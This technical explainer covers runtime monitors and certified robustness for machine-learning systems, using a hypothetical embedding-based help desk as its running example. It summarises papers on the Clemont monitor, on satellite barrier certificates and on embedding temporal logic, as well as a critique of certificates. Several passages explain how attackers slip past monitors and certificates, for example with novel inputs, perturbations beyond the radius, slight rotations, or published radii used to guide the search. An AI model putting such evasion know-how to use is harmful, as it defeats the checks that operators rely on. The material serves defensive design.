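A runtime monitor checks a system's decisions only on the inputs it actually receives. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every past input with its decision. When a new input arrives, Clemont looks for past inputs within a set distance ε of it that received a different decision. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a person to examine.

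The monitor doesn't depend on how the model works, so it can handle models that are too large to verify. Its main difficulty is searching a history that keeps growing. Comparing a new input with n past inputs of d coordinates each takes about d × n operations. For the help desk, that is 768 million operations for each new input after one day and about 280 billion after a year.

Gupta and colleagues compare several ways to speed up the search:

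- A k-d tree repeatedly splits the space in two, so the search can skip regions that are too far away.
- A sorting method called SNN gives each input a number, such as its position along a fixed direction. Two inputs whose numbers differ by more than ε can't be within ε of each other, so the search skips them.
- Their own method divides every coordinate into intervals of width ε and records which cells already contain an input. It uses a binary decision diagram, a compact structure from hardware verification. It then computes exact distances only for inputs in the same or neighbouring cells.

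The cell-based method works only when distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Two inputs are then close only if they are close in every coordinate, so Clemont can also split the coordinates among several processors and keep the matches that all of them find.

Trees and sorted lists are slow to update, so Clemont keeps recent inputs in a small buffer and compares each new input with all of them directly. When the buffer is full, Clemont adds the buffered inputs to the long-term history and rebuilds the index.

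These methods help less when embeddings have many coordinates. For n past inputs with d coordinates each, the worst-case time for a k-d tree grows as d × n^(1 − 1/d), plus the time to report the matches. With 10.5 million past inputs, this is about a quarter of the time for direct comparison if there are 12 coordinates, but only 2% less than direct comparison if there are 768.

In tests with up to tens of thousands of decisions, direct comparison was the fastest method in every category. Gupta and colleagues then ran the monitors on 10.5 million decisions with 12 or 24 coordinates. The method with cells was fastest with few coordinates and a large ε, while direct comparison and SNN did reasonably well throughout. With more coordinates, the method with cells became the slowest, though it ran much faster on several processors.

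Reported times for image models with more than 350 million parameters and 150,000 input values range from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. A few seconds would be too slow for one machine receiving 12 requests a second. The desk could keep only recent requests in its history, but it would then miss conflicts with older ones.

The monitors found violations in every test except a few that checked fairness in decisions about people. Models trained to be robust or fair had fewer violations but still had some. In a test with blurred or otherwise corrupted images, stronger corruption usually produced fewer alarms. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the strongly corrupted images were more than ε from the originals, so a different label no longer counted as a violation.

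### Silence proves nothing about unseen inputs

An alarm proves that the model isn't robust everywhere, because the monitor has found two close inputs with different decisions. Gupta and colleagues state as a theorem that the absence of alarms doesn't prove the model is robust everywhere. A fragile pair triggers an alarm only if both inputs occur in the traffic. If no two requests in a day are within ε of each other, the monitor raises no alarm, even if every decision is fragile.

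An operator should therefore count how many close pairs the monitor has compared, because a lack of alarms is evidence only if there were some. No alarms over 3,000 close pairs, for example, is some evidence about ordinary traffic. An attacker who changes a request that nobody has sent before also won't cause an alarm, because the history contains nothing to compare it with.

Some alarms are also unavoidable, because similar requests such as "cancel my account" and "don't cancel my account" need different decisions. And if two similar requests both go to the same wrong team, the monitor raises no alarm.

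If the help desk measures distance with the encoder it already uses for routing, the monitor adds little to a log of exact radii. Two requests within ε of each other can go to different teams only if a boundary runs between them, so both must have radii of at most ε, and the log already shows that they are fragile. A monitor adds more when it measures distance without the routing encoder. In their tests with corrupted images, Gupta and colleagues used DINOv2, a separate image encoder, to decide which images were similar.

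### Verifying the region just ahead

A monitor can also check where a system might go next. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents such a monitor for a simulated satellite approaching another. A small neural network, called a barrier function, gives positive values to states considered safe and negative values to unsafe ones. The satellite stays safe if its movement can never bring the value below zero.

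Proving this for all possible states can take too long. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier hadn't finished after two hours. At each step, the monitor instead uses the thrusters' known limits to compute a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If that region includes an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the condition only along the part of the boundary inside the region. If the check fails, a backup controller can take over.

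The guarantee holds only if the region contains every state the satellite can reach, the verifier is correct, and each check finishes before the next observation. Henzinger and colleagues report an average of less than 16 milliseconds per step, well below the 100 milliseconds available. However, a single late check would break the guarantee, so the maximum time matters more than the average. They warn that checks can take longer near the boundary, where the backup controller may also have too little time to react.

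For the network that the conventional verifier couldn't finish checking, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead.

The help desk could use the same idea for a conversation, where each new message moves the embedding. If the radius is 0.32 and no message can move the embedding by more than 0.1, the next three messages can't change the routing. But nobody has such a limit for messages, as they do for a satellite's thrusters, so the desk would have to compute a new certificate after each message.

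### Rules about sequences of embeddings

Some rules concern the order of events. For example, a help desk's agent might have to verify an employee's identity before sending a backup code. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) expresses such rules for robots with cameras. An operator supplies reference images of a situation, such as an empty gripper. The monitor treats the situation as present if the current image's embedding is within a threshold distance of a reference embedding. The operator can build rules from these conditions using "always", "eventually" and "until".

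In one example, the rule is that the gripper must never hold the object. The distances to the nearest reference image at four successive moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the threshold of 0.409 by 0.018, so the monitor reports a violation.

This excess is also a certified radius in embedding space. Moving an embedding by r changes its distance to the nearest reference by at most r, so the monitor would still report a violation if every embedding in the sequence moved by less than 0.018. But the radius doesn't limit how far a change in the camera image can move the embedding, and it doesn't show that the embedding reflects whether the gripper is holding the object.

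Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold from labelled example runs, either by balancing missed events against false alarms or by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns examples into a guarantee. For the conformal method, they record the largest distance in each run at which the situation was still present. With 19 runs and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these distances. If a new run comes from the same source as the examples, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor will recognise the situation whenever it is present in that run. The guarantee covers ordinary variation but not changes made by an attacker.

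In a simple driving simulation, the conformal threshold raised the share of real events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On five recordings of real robots, the monitor agreed with the human labels 94% of the time, compared with 57% for a small language model that read the images. The monitor got the order of events right in four of the five recordings.

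### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, and may even reduce security if people trust it too much. Their main point is that an input can be certified after an attacker has altered it. If an altered screenshot sends a request to the wrong team, a certificate for that screenshot guarantees only that the request will still go to that team after further small changes. They conclude that operators can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

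That conclusion is too strong. If the certified radius of the received screenshot is 0.05 and the original is within 0.05 of it, the original gets the same decision, because the distance is the same in both directions. The certificate therefore shows that the attacker either made a larger change or didn't alter the decision. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works when the operator knows the attacker's limit. In practice, operators rarely know it, and an attacker can exceed most certified radii without anyone noticing.

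The attacker can also make changes that the certificate measures poorly, such as rotating an image slightly. A person would hardly notice the rotation, but it changes many pixels at once and usually falls outside a Euclidean radius.

A published radius can also help an attacker, who can skip the region it certifies as free of successful attacks and start searching outside it. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The help desk loses nothing by following this advice, because employees don't need to see the radius.

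They also answer two objections. The first is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They accept this but expect the word "guarantee" to lead operators to neglect other defences. The second is that researchers develop certificates for technical users and aren't responsible for how others understand them. They reply that technical users also need to know the certificates' limits, and that misunderstandings will matter more as the methods spread.

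The first objection seems right for an operator who keeps the other defences. Cullen and colleagues don't measure whether operators actually drop them, but they call for studies of how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. Their warning is easiest to act on when every certificate comes with a statement of its limits, which requires good records.

### What an operator should log

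Cullen and colleagues note that, for smaller organisations, recording certificates may be enough to satisfy auditors. A record is useful only if someone can later tell what the certificate covered. For the help desk, the record could contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | At most two swaps from synonym list 7 |
| Radius and where it applies | 0.32, Euclidean distance in embedding space |
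| Method and failure probability | Exact half-space distance, no sampling |
| Embedding used for the decision | The stored vector, 768 numbers |
| Encoder version | Version 4, 32-bit arithmetic, processor model |
| Gallery version and search method | Snapshot of 1 October, exact search |
| Outcome | Certified, or abstained with the reason |

The desk should also log the source of the perturbation set and the date when somebody last measured the errors or updated the synonym list, because real errors can outgrow the set, as they did for older payment records in the CAGE experiments. For a smoothed decision, the log should also include the noise level and the number of copies.

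Any report of an average radius has to include the abstention rate, because a system can raise its average by declining to certify difficult requests. A system that certifies 5% of requests at a radius of 0.2 has a larger average among its certified requests than one that certifies 90% at 0.05, but it leaves 95% of its traffic without a guarantee. The desk should also record the abstention rate for each team, because an overall rate of 10% could hide a rare kind of request that almost never gets a certificate.

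A sudden rise in abstentions deserves investigation. Somebody may have published an article that closely resembles an existing one, employees may have started asking about a new problem, or an attacker may be sending requests close to a boundary. The recorded reasons help distinguish these cases. If a new article is the cause, the desk can use the gallery version in each record to find every certificate issued before the article appeared and recheck only those.
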